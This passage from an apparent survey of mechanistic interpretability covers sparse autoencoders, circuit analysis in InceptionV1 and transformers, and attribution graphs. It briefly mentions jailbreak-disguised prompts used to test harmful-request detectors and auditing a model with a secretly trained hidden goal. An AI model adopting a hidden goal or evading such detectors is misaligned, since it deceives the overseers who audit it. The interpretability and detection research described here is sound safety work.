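Language researchers had also used sparse dictionaries for years before anyone applied them to superposition, as *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) recounts. Much of that work concerned word vectors. To test whether a dimension of a word vector meant anything, researchers showed people several words that scored highly on it and one that didn't belong, and asked them to pick out the intruder. Murphy and colleagues (2012) found that people succeeded 46% of the time with ordinary compressed vectors and 92%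 with sparse ones. Faruqui and colleagues (2015) tested another kind of sparse vector and reported a smaller improvement, from 57% to 71%, with more agreement among annotators. In 2017, Subramanian and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to make sparse word vectors, which did better than Faruqui's on the intruder test.

In 2021, Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to all layers of the transformer BERT together. Some of the dictionary elements they found detect repeated patterns. Klindt and colleagues suggest these may be related to induction heads, the attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. Anthropic described induction heads in 2022.

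### From a one-layer model to Claude

Lee Sharkey and colleagues were the first to propose sparse autoencoders as a response to *Toy Models of Superposition*, and tried them on a one-layer transformer. Others took up the idea, which led to *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* by Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (manuscript 2023, published 2024). Cunningham scored features from a six-layer model with the method OpenAI had used on GPT-2's neurons, and the features scored substantially higher than neurons did.

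*Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023) examined a single dictionary much more closely. The team trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, then trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activation vectors. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 items, and most of the analysis used one with 4,096.

One of its features responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where it is strongly active. When the team set the feature to its maximum while the model was continuing a list of numbers, the model wrote Arabic characters instead. The team found no equivalent neuron. The most similar one responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and 27 neurons contributed noticeably to the feature's direction.

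The team chose such examples because they were easy to check. For a broader sample, one of its members rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons, though this rests on one person's judgment. In an automated test, Claude guessed which tokens each feature or neuron made more likely, based on an explanation of it. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing at random would give 50%.

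A readable dictionary could still miss most of what the layer does, so Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted text. The dictionary with 4,096 features preserved 79% of the layer's contribution, and the largest dictionary preserved 94.5%. They warned that 79% did not mean they were 79% of the way to understanding the layer, because they expected the remainder to need more and more features.

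Much of the paper's presentation came from Distill. Olah and Shan Carter, who had worked on the activation atlas, were among its co-authors. Readers could browse a page for each feature, showing the text that activated it, and explore a two-dimensional map that placed features with similar directions close together. For the Arabic feature, the team reused a plot that Cammarata had devised for curve detectors, which weights each example by how strongly it activates the unit. Because earlier work had concentrated on the most strongly activating examples, the team showed raters text from the whole range of activations.

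Features for Australia, Canada and Africa resembled the region neurons in CLIP, but none of the features clearly resembled CLIP's emotion neurons.

Anthropic moved on to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in May 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on it, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. They worked on the residual stream halfway through the model, partly because it is smaller than an MLP layer and so takes less compute to process. The residual stream is also where the case for superposition is strongest.

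Some of the features were abstract. One for the Golden Gate Bridge also activated on pictures of the bridge, although the SAEs had been trained only on text. Others related to deception, flattery and security flaws in code. Templeton and colleagues cautioned that a model can have a feature for lies without tending to lie.

Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many features were dead, meaning they never activated in 10 million tokens. The share of dead features was 2% in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, leaving the largest with about 12 million working features.

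In June 2024 Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, including Goh from the old Circuits team, described a 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They used TopK and reduced the share of dead features to 7%. But when they replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The variance an SAE fails to reconstruct, whether a third or much less, can have a large effect on the model's predictions.

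### Splitting, absorption and unstable dictionaries

Bricken's team noticed that a single feature in a small dictionary could become several in a larger one, which they called feature splitting. A dictionary of 512 items had one feature that responded to base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 items had three, and one of 16,384 had many more.

Splitting sometimes revealed real distinctions. Of the three base64 features, one responded mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. The digit feature made further digits less likely, which puzzled the team until they realized that the tokenizer would have merged two neighboring digits into one token. The third feature seemed to follow no rule until they decoded the strings that activated it and found readable text.

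Other splits are harder to interpret. One large dictionary had more than a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics or machine learning. The model may represent these as separate cases, since the nouns that follow "the" in a physics text differ from those in a recipe. It may also represent "the" and "physics" separately, with the SAE merging them because its training penalizes one active feature less than two. Bricken and colleagues thought the first explanation was at least partly right. They conjectured that a small dictionary summarizes the model's true features coarsely and a large one in more detail, but acknowledged that there might be no correct number of features.

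The preference for a single active item can also keep an item from activating on some examples of its feature. Suppose the model represents Arabic script with a direction u and the Arabic prefix "al-" with a perpendicular direction v, both of length 1. On the prefix, the activation vector is u + v. Two separate items rebuild it with a total activation of 2, while one combined item pointing along u + v rebuilds it just as well with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The penalty is lower for the combined item, so the general item for Arabic script does not activate on "al-".

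David Chanin and colleagues named this problem feature absorption in 2024. In their example, a feature for words that start with "s" failed to fire on "short" because a feature specific to "short" fired instead. The Arabic feature in *Towards Monosemanticity* similarly missed "al-" five times in a random sample, and another Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. A label such as "Arabic script" can therefore fit every example on which a feature fires, even if the feature is an unreliable detector of Arabic script. Matryoshka SAEs reduce the problem by training nested dictionaries of increasing size, so that the smaller, more general dictionaries have to reconstruct activations without the specific features in the larger ones.

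It is also unclear how much of a dictionary reflects the model and how much reflects the training run. Bricken's team trained a second transformer from a different random starting point and gave it its own SAE. For the median feature in the first dictionary, the closest match in the second had a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. They took this as evidence that the features exist to some extent beyond one model.

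Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported a less encouraging result in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). They trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on one layer of the open model Llama 3 8B, changing only the SAE's random starting weights. Two runs shared only about 30% of their features. The two studies measured similarity differently, so their results don't contradict each other. But if most features can change while the model stays the same, no single dictionary can be the definitive list of the model's concepts.

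### What a dictionary does with a curve

Vision researchers had already found features that have no definite count. InceptionV1 has a family of neurons that detect curves. Each responds most strongly to curves at one angle and more weakly at nearby angles, so neighboring detectors overlap. Angle is continuous, so there is no definite number of curve angles that the network represents. The Circuits researchers could treat the neurons as a family because the network had a fixed number of them, but the network does not limit how many features an SAE can have.

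Suppose a model stores an angle as a point on a circle in two dimensions. An SAE with four items, pointing up, down, left and right, can rebuild any point on the circle exactly. A point halfway between two items needs both, with a total activation of 1.41. With eight evenly spaced items the highest total falls to 1.08, and with 32 to 1.005. Each increase in the number of items lowers the penalty slightly, so larger SAEs keep dividing the circle into smaller arcs. The reconstruction stays accurate, but no single item shows that the points form a circle.

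In 2023, Bricken and colleagues suggested that some features might be "manifolds", meaning curves or surfaces rather than single directions, and that this might explain why features kept splitting.

Evidence soon came from *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), in which Joshua Engels and colleagues looked for groups of SAE features with similar directions and plotted the activations that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and another open model, Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay in order around a circle, as did the months of the year. When the researchers moved the model's internal state around such a circle, its answers to questions like "what day is two days after Monday?" changed accordingly. The model therefore used the circle, which the researchers could see only by studying the features together.

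*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), by Wes Gurnee, Olah and others at Anthropic, describes a more elaborate case. To reproduce text with a fixed line width, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to track how many characters it has written since the last line break. It represents the count as a position along a curve that bends through several dimensions. Individual dictionary features respond to overlapping ranges of counts, much as curve detectors respond to overlapping ranges of angles. Attention heads rotate the curve to compare the current count with the line width. That operation is much easier to describe for the whole curve than feature by feature.

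SAEs can still help researchers study continuous quantities, since both teams used dictionaries to find the shapes. But researchers have to look for families of features, as the Circuits team did, because a list of separately labeled features doesn't show which ones belong together.

### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

By early 2025, researchers had published many SAE dictionaries but had little evidence of what they were good for. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore tested SAEs on a practical task, detecting when a user asks a chatbot for something harmful. They compared SAEs with linear probes, which are classifiers that take a weighted sum of all the activations in a layer and learn the weights from labeled examples.

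The team expected linear probes to perform better on familiar data, because the probes learn directly from the labels. The more important test used unfamiliar data. A classifier that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns, so it should perform better when the prompts change.

The researchers used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and a training set of 4,046 prompts. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. Other prompts looked harmful but were innocent, such as those that asked only how many words a harmful text contained. The 3,850 unfamiliar prompts came from other collections and used different tricks.

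The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A classifier that used the single best SAE feature could not fit the training set. With about 20 features it did well on familiar prompts but was distinctly worse than the linear probe on new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

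Part of the trouble was that the SAEs had lost information that mattered more on unfamiliar prompts. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, it scored 0.002 lower on familiar test prompts but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones.

The dictionaries did help expose a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated the two classes detected question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The team fixed the data, which probably made the linear probe better too. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods without SAEs could find such flaws about as well. In their wider comparison, SAE probes did not consistently beat the alternatives even under difficult conditions, according to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*.

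Smith and colleagues said they would give SAE research lower priority, and speculated that the field had invested too much in it. They based this on their own experiment and on several failures by other groups, including failed attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment did not test the main claims for SAEs. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce classifiers that generalize much better. He thought the experiment tested a separate idea, that classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He also pointed out that a linear probe used only as a classifier explains nothing, so if it beats an SAE, that counts more against the need for interpretability on that task than against SAEs in particular. Another commenter added that a fairer test would use the SAE to predict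 the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse a request.

This defense works better for SAEs as a scientific tool than as a practical one. The model evidently had a direction that tracked harmful intent, since the linear probe found it, but an SAE user would have had trouble finding it. The DeepMind team could not tell whether the concept was missing from the dictionary or was never one of the model's basic concepts.

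Marks had modest expectations for SAEs. He saw them as a kind of clustering, loosely tied to the model's mechanisms, and thought they could help where suitable labeled data is hard to get. He and his colleagues had removed a classifier's reliance on gender without using gender labels, by having a person switch off the relevant features. He acknowledged that deleting gendered words later proved to work well on the same task.

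By December 2025 the two sides had moved closer together. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, DeepMind's interpretability team called SAEs a powerful tool for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. Researchers had used them to find representations of which people and places a model knows about, and to uncover a goal that other researchers had secretly trained into a model. For concepts researchers can already name, the team recommended collecting examples and using a simpler method. It also regretted spending much of 2024 improving reconstruction scores, because no one knew how much a better score mattered.

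SAEs still have this narrower role in 2026. They supply candidate features that researchers then examine by other means, as Ferrando's team did with blank images and Cardoso's did with optimized prompts. Researchers also use related dictionaries, called transcoders, to trace circuits.

### SAEs return to vision

Language model researchers had used SAEs to address polysemantic neurons, a problem they took from work on InceptionV1. In 2024, Liv Gorton trained SAEs on that network's early layers in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. The SAEs found additional curve detectors at angles the known curve neurons had missed, and they split some polysemantic neurons into features with clearer meanings.

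The result shows that studying neurons one at a time can miss directions that make sense to a person. It is weaker evidence that the network uses each new detector as a separate feature. If two neighboring curve neurons both respond somewhat to an angle between their preferred angles, an SAE can reduce its penalty by adding an item for that angle, as it does on the circle.

Researchers also found curve detectors in vision transformers, which divide a picture into square patches and process them like tokens. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes SAEs for three such networks, including CLIP's image encoder, and about 6,600 hand-labeled features. In the second layer of a standard vision transformer, the researchers repeated the Circuits team's test with curves at many angles. Each detector preferred one angle, and together they covered the full circle.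 This supports the universality claim in *Zoom In* across two very different architectures, at least for one simple family of features.

Other features reflected the new architecture. A detector for L-shaped corners responded only when the whole corner fell within one patch. In blind ratings by the researchers and 16 people from outside the field, SAE features were easier to interpret than neurons in every layer. The ratings were lower in the middle layers, where features often represented things like the narrow space between two objects.

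The gap between describing activations and using them reappeared in vision. *Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on CLIP's image vectors and strengthened whichever features were active for a picture, which raised accuracy by up to 4.12 percentage points without labels. But the paper's algebra shows that strengthening all the active features equally moves the vector away from the average image vector, apart from a term for the SAE's reconstruction error, so a method that never identifies individual features could do nearly the same.

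Replacing CLIP's vectors with the SAE's reconstruction worked much less well. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, it reduced one CLIP version's accuracy from 56.6% to 39.5% at best. When the researchers used labeled examples to choose which features to strengthen, accuracy on another dataset rose by as much as 21.44 points, but steering CLIP's vectors directly with the same labels gained 20.16 points. Chatzoudis and colleagues concluded that the features most useful for rebuilding an image vector often differ from those most useful for classifying the image.

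## Circuits, from curve detectors to transformers

*Zoom In* claimed that researchers could read from a network's weights how it computes one feature from others, which even a well-labeled list of features doesn't show. The Circuits team tested this claim most thoroughly on ten neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curves, and the evidence it gathered on them is still a useful standard for judging claims about language models.

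### Ten neurons that detect curves

The ten neurons are in mixed3b, an early layer. They respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron at a different angle. The team picked curves as a modest step from edges, which nearly everyone agreed networks detect, toward things like faces, which many researchers doubted they detect. Curves are also easy to draw, so the team could make as many test images as it wanted.

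Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves. Each deals with a different way of being wrong.

1. Feature visualization. Images optimized to excite the neurons show curves, even when the program rewards variety. This counts against the idea that the neurons respond to something that merely accompanies curves.
2. Dataset examples. Photographs that excite a neuron strongly contain curves at the expected angle, and those that excite it moderately contain flatter or misaligned ones. A common second trigger would show up here.
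3. Synthetic examples. Drawings let the team change one property at a time. They rule out a dependence on color or brightness, and they show that straight lines and sharp corners don't excite the neurons strongly.
4. Joint tuning. When the team rotated a photograph that excited one neuron, that neuron gradually stopped firing and its neighbor started. The neurons therefore detect rotated versions of one thing, not ten different things that happen to involve curves.
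5. How the feature is built. The weights leading into the neurons form a recognizable procedure for detecting curves. The team saw no sign of a second procedure, which makes a hidden trigger less likely, though it could not explain many of the smaller weights.
6. How the feature is used. Later neurons that rely on the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces. This counts against the possibility that the response to curves is a side effect with no role in the network.
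7. A handwritten replacement. The team set the weights by hand, following its own explanation, and got neurons that behave much like the trained ones. An explanation that left out a necessary step would have failed this test.

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) works through the first four arguments in detail. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly each one excited the neuron. The strongest activations came almost entirely from curves. But weak activations are far more common, and many of the images that produced them seemed to contain no curve. When the team weighted each activation level by how much it adds to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total.

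The team attributed much of the remainder to labeling errors. It made pictures of how earlier neurons contributed to each activation, and many of the pictures showed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. He had looked at so many curves that he was seeing afterimages. The pictures are useful evidence but not independent of the explanation, because most of the neuron's strong inputs are themselves curve and line detectors. A picture of their contributions may look curved whatever the photograph contains.

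The drawings gave cleaner results. Some simple drawn curves excited a neuron 24 standard deviations more than the average image did. The response grew as the team gradually rounded the corner where two drawn lines met. The neurons are good curve detectors but fragile, since barely visible changes in angle or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

The family of ten curve detectors also had two large gaps in the angles it covered. The team found neurons that respond to curves at two different angles and partly fill these gaps. Gorton later found more curve detectors using sparse autoencoders, which shows that the team had not found the whole family.

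The team acknowledged that the seven arguments don't rule out a rare second trigger. Studying the curve family also took months, though the team had expected it to take a week. In the 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah estimated that the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons quite well, but it had not studied most of those as closely as the curve family.

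### Reading the weights

A curve detector in mixed3b receives input from each neuron in the earlier layer through a five-by-five grid of weights, one for each position in its window. Some of those earlier neurons are rougher curve detectors. When one of them detects curves at the same angle as the later neuron, the large positive weights between the two lie along a curve, surrounded by weights that are zero or slightly negative. The later neuron therefore fires when small curves line up along the path of a larger one. Olah's team called this a search for "tangent curves".

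The negative weights around the curve keep the later neuron from responding to curly textures. Suppose, to simplify, that five positions along the curve each have a weight of 0.4 and the other 20 each have a weight of −0.1. A single arc that excites the earlier neuron at just those five positions contributes 5 × 0.4 = 2. A texture full of small arcs excites it at all 25 positions and contributes 2 − 20 × 0.1 = 0.

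Earlier detectors for the opposite angle have negative weights along the same path. The whole pattern rotates with the angle from one detector in the family to the next, so understanding one detector means understanding most of the others. Without this symmetry, the circuit would probably have been too large to explain. The grids are slightly idealized because InceptionV1 computes these connections in two steps with a ReLU in between, and the team ignored the ReLU when multiplying the steps together.

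The dog-head circuit spans four layers and has mirrored pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads. The pathways stay separate for three layers and inhibit each other. Neurons for a head with a neck respond to the head only on the correct side of the neck. Where the pathways join, their weights spread out from the center in different directions, so that the snout ends up in the same place for both orientations. A much simpler network could have responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snouts, and the team was surprised that training had produced a circuit sensitive to how the parts are arranged.

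This account predicts which images the network will misclassify if someone damages one pathway. Olah reported that removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right.

### Fifty thousand weights by hand

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, January 2021) presented the handwritten replacement. A short Python program filled in around 50,000 weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers. Simple edge filters feed short line detectors, which feed detectors for longer lines and rough curves, which feed the final curve detectors. The handwritten neurons responded approximately as the trained ones did to drawn curves of many sizes and angles. They handled color and texture less well, which the program mostly left out.

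The team also put the handwritten neurons into InceptionV1. In *200 COP in MI*, a list of open research problems, Neel Nanda writes that this "(mostly)" recovered the original performance. This is weaker evidence than the comparison on drawn curves, because ten neurons may have little effect on a classifier's overall accuracy. Recovering performance is impressive only to the extent that deleting the neurons would have reduced it. Nanda lists as an open problem how much performance a better handwritten version could recover.

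### Attention heads instead of convolutions

A transformer has no spatial grids of weights to look at, and an attention head's four matrices mean little individually, because one could change W_Q and cancel the change in W_K. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage and colleagues therefore studied two products of these matrices. The query-key circuit, W_QᵀW_K, sets the attention score between positions i and j, which is x_iᵀW_QᵀW_K x_j. The output-value circuit, W_O W_V, turns the vector at the attended position into what the head adds to the residual stream.

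In a model with a single attention layer and no MLP, the vectors x_i come directly from the tokens. Each circuit can therefore be written as a table with a row and a column for every token, by multiplying the two products by the matrices that convert tokens into vectors and vectors into next-token scores. The query-key table gives the attention score for any token attending to any other, and the output-value table gives the effect of the attended token on the score of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. The tokens in these tables need no interpretation, unlike the neurons that InceptionV1's weights connect.

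The tables showed that many heads complete phrases with a gap in them. For example, a head raises the score of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". But what the head adds depends only on the word it attends to, so if it attends to "keep" in both cases, it has to raise "mind" and "bay" together. The weights therefore predict that the head will also make two specific mistakes more likely, "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

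In a two-layer model, a head in the second layer can use the output of a head in the first. Suppose a text contains "Vernon Dursley" and later "Vernon" again. A first-layer head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Dursley" also carries information about "Vernon". A second-layer head matches the current token, "Vernon", with this copied information, attends to "Dursley" and raises the score of "Dursley" as the next token. Elhage and colleagues called the second head an induction head. They tested such heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of English is useless, and the heads still attended to the right positions. The weights were also consistent with this explanation, since the output-value circuit mostly raised the score of whichever token the head attended to.

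Catherine Olsson, Elhage and others followed this up in *In-Context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), which examined 34 transformers during training. They measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, a rough measure of how well it uses earlier text. The difference grew abruptly early in training, in the same short period when induction heads formed. One-layer models, which can't normally form induction heads, showed no such jump. When the researchers changed the architecture so that one layer was enough to form them, the difference jumped in those models too.

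Removing induction heads from small models removed most of the improvement in in-context learning. For large models with MLP layers, the evidence was mainly that induction heads formed at the same time as in-context learning improved. This evidence is weaker because other abilities could have developed then too.

### Finding Mary in GPT-2

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) went further by explaining a behavior of GPT-2 small, a real language model with 144 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". The researchers identified 26 heads that contribute to this prediction. Some detect that "John" occurs twice. Others carry this information to the end of the prompt, where it reduces attention to "John", and a final group copies the remaining name into the prediction.

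They found the heads mainly by replacing activations with those from other sentences, then tested the circuit as a whole. They measured the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", which averaged 3.56 in the full model. To isolate the circuit, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences of the same form with different names. The difference was then 3.10, or 87% of the original. They also checked that each head in the circuit contributed, and that removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model had similar effects.

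The circuit passed the last check for randomly chosen groups of heads but failed it badly for groups the researchers picked to make it fail. They also found backup heads, which normally do little but copy the name when the usual heads are missing. A researcher who removes one head from GPT-2 and sees no change therefore can't conclude that the head was doing nothing. InceptionV1's curve circuit had not posed this kind of problem.

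An average score also doesn't show whether a circuit gets the right answers in the same way as the model. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore compared their mistakes. The handmade circuits it tested, including the indirect-object circuit, and most automatically extracted circuits reproduced a model's correct answers far better than its particular wrong ones. Some of the mistakes missing from the indirect-object circuit returned when the researchers added computations that the original circuit had left out. Circuit research had once met this standard of reproducing mistakes, at least for a very small model, when the one-layer tables accounted for the mistake "keep in bay".

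*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) reported a less favorable result for a vision transformer. With a circuit kept intact and everything else disrupted, the model did about as badly as with a random set of features of the same size. Restoring the most active 3–4% of the other features brought back almost all of the original performance, while restoring features around the random set did not help. The circuit therefore contained something essential but could not work alone. The test may account for part of the failure, because it replaced the missing features with noise, which is harsher than the averages Wang's team used.

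### Graphs for a single prompt

The indirect-object circuit consists of attention heads. MLP layers remained a problem because their neurons are hard to label. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) addressed this with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It takes the input of each MLP layer and uses a large dictionary of features to predict the outputs of that layer and all later ones. In the resulting replacement model, these features take the place of the MLP layers.

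For one prompt, the researchers run the original model and record where each attention head attended. They hold those attention patterns fixed in the replacement model and add a correction wherever the transcoder's prediction was wrong, so that the replacement gives exactly the original output. With attention fixed, the effect of one feature on the input of another is simple to calculate. If a feature has an activation of 2 and its path to a later feature has a strength of 0.3, it contributes 0.6 to the later feature's input. A program then makes an attribution graph by drawing each feature as a point and each contribution as an arrow, and deleting the arrows that matter least to the output.

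Anthropic's best-known example uses Claude 3.5 Haiku and a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas excite features for Texas, which combine with features for capital cities to excite a feature that makes "Austin" more likely. A direct arrow also runs from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut as well as the two-step route. To test the two-step route, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and added California features from another prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento".

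Anthropic reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and the published examples came from that quarter. Without the corrections, the replacement model for a smaller 18-layer transformer predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. The method also fixes attention patterns in advance, so the graphs omit the entire query-key half of the earlier framework, which describes why a head attends where it does. In July 2025 Anthropic added a way to trace attention scores back to features, which fills part of this gap.

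The curve circuit's weights are the same for every image, so a claim about them covers images nobody has tested. An arrow in an attribution graph, however, describes only one prompt, so another question about capitals may need another graph. Anthropic accepted this restriction mainly to avoid misleading connections between features, as Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

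The earlier example of three features stored in two numbers shows where these connections come from. The network only has to copy each feature, but the three directions are 120 degrees apart, so the weights between stored and recovered features include six of −0.5 as well as the three weights of 1 that do the copying. The six look like inhibition between the features but are only a side effect of fitting three features into two numbers. Most features are inactive on any one prompt, and an inactive feature contributes nothing whatever its weights, so a graph of one prompt leaves out most of these interference weights.

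### Two attempts to return to the weights

OpenAI tried to make the weights easier to read by changing how it trained the model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues forced most weights to be zero throughout training, leaving about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models, so each neuron had only a few connections. They then searched for the smallest part of the model that could perform each of a set of simple tasks. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with a similar loss.

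One circuit determines whether a Python string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. Two MLP neurons produce one signal for the presence of a quotation mark and another for its type. An attention head later uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. A person can follow this circuit from start to finish, much like the curve circuit.

However, the method explains new, sparse models rather than the ones people use, and the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. According to Turner and colleagues, a later replication by Drori found that such circuits can be small and readable yet misrepresent what the model computes. A search that rewards small circuits may find a simple way to do the task even though the full model does it differently.

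Turner's team at Anthropic took the opposite approach in August 2026 and looked for the useful weights in a model trained normally. The team rewrote a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million weights that directly connect tokens, positions, transcoder features and output scores. In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN", but the largest direct weight from "IN" favors "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.

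Other weights were misleading in a subtler way. One feature fires on new lines in computer code, yet its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, and the weight from the newline token is small. Another path through the attention layer nearly cancels the position weights, so they have almost no effect. The feature gets its main signal from attention to earlier code, and strong negative weights stop it from firing on other kinds of blank space. The Circuits team could explain curve detectors by reading only the largest weights, but doing the same here would have given the wrong explanation.

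Turner and colleagues ranked weights by how much each one changes the model's output probabilities, averaged over real text. Deleting the lowest-ranked 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, and deleting 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But when they estimated how individual weights affect the loss, nearly half of a random sample helped on average. A one-layer model would still have tens of millions of weights to explain. They concluded that better filtering won't be enough and that researchers need a different way to divide up the model.

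### Language circuits and the seven arguments

The three main kinds of language circuit meet only part of the standard that the curve study set.

| Argument | Induction heads | Indirect-object circuit | Attribution graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | No | No | No |
| Dataset examples | Yes | Limited | Yes |
| Synthetic examples | Repeated random tokens | Sentences from templates | Prompts written for the study |
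| Joint tuning | No | No | Rarely |
| How it is built | From weights, in small models | By swapping activations | For one prompt |
| How it is used | From weights, in small models | By swapping activations | For one prompt |
| Handwritten replacement | No | No | No |

Feature visualization is missing for language models because it works badly on text. Joint tuning needs an input that can change smoothly from activating one feature to activating the next, as a photograph does when it is rotated. Little in language varies this way, apart from quantities like the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

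The most important difference is in the entries for how a feature is built and used. In the curve study, these arguments came from the weights, so they were a check on anything the test images might have missed. Swapped activations and attribution graphs also show causes, but only on chosen inputs, so they do little to rule out a second role elsewhere. Connections are still useful evidence, as Anthropic reported in May 2026 that a feature's downstream connections predict whether strengthening it will change the model's behavior.

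Writing a replacement for an attention head by hand is hard. A person can draw a curve on a five-by-five grid, but an attention head reads directions in a residual stream that has no natural axes and that every other component also uses. A researcher would need to know how all the earlier layers represent names, positions and repetition. Backup heads would also make the result difficult to judge, since the model might work well even if the handwritten head did nothing.

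Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, proposed a partial substitute called *Causal scrubbing*. The researcher replaces an activation with one from a different input that should be equivalent if the explanation is correct. If a head is thought to register only whether a name is repeated, swapping in its output from any other sentence with a repeated name should not hurt performance. A large drop in performance means the explanation is missing something. The test is easier than writing weights by hand, but it checks the explanation only against a chosen behavior and set of texts. For the indirect-object circuit, the test measures whether loss stays low on artificial sentences, so passing it supports a much narrower claim than that ten neurons detect curves in any photograph.

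### Universality since 2020

The evidence that different networks form the same curve circuits has improved since *Zoom In*. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* traced a curve feature back through a vision transformer and found nearly the same sequence as in InceptionV1. Color contrast features combine into lines, lines into curves, and lines and curves into a more complex curve. Nothing in the transformer's architecture should make it match InceptionV1, so the shared sequence probably comes from the training photographs or the task.

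Olah's team had also described neurons that detect a boundary between fine and coarse patterns, which nobody had expected to find. The team wrote that discovering an unknown feature first in a network and then in a brain would be extremely strong evidence for universality, and some neuroscientists suggested these neurons as a candidate. In 2023, Zhiwei Ding and colleagues reported neurons in the mouse visual cortex whose field of view has two distinct parts, often divided where fine patterns meet coarse ones. This comes close to the prediction, though the mouse neurons also have properties that the InceptionV1 neurons were not known to have.

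In language models, induction heads are the strongest case of a component recurring across models, since Olsson's team found them in every model they examined with at least two layers. There is also some evidence that a single model reuses components for different tasks. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found that the indirect-object circuit in a larger version of GPT-2 shares about 78% of its heads with a circuit for answering questions about colored objects.

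Individual neurons recur much less across models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights. Only 1–5% of neurons consistently fired on the same inputs as a neuron in the other models. These neurons were easier to interpret than most, which suggests that researchers who study the clearest neurons will overestimate how common universal neurons are.

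In 2023, Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Nanda found a mixture of the two in small networks trained on a mathematical operation. The networks all used the same general method, but it has several interchangeable building blocks, and which ones a network learned varied between training runs. A "periodic table" of such methods seems more realistic than one of neurons, but it would save less work because researchers would still have to find where each new model carries out each method.

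Comparing models may also help distinguish interference weights from useful ones. Olah, Turner and Conerly trained pairs of toy models from different random starting points and compared the weights between the same features. The useful weights were large in both models, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. With longer training, the useful weights matched perfectly, and the interference weights became more regular but still didn't match.

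## From editing image generators to editing facts in language models

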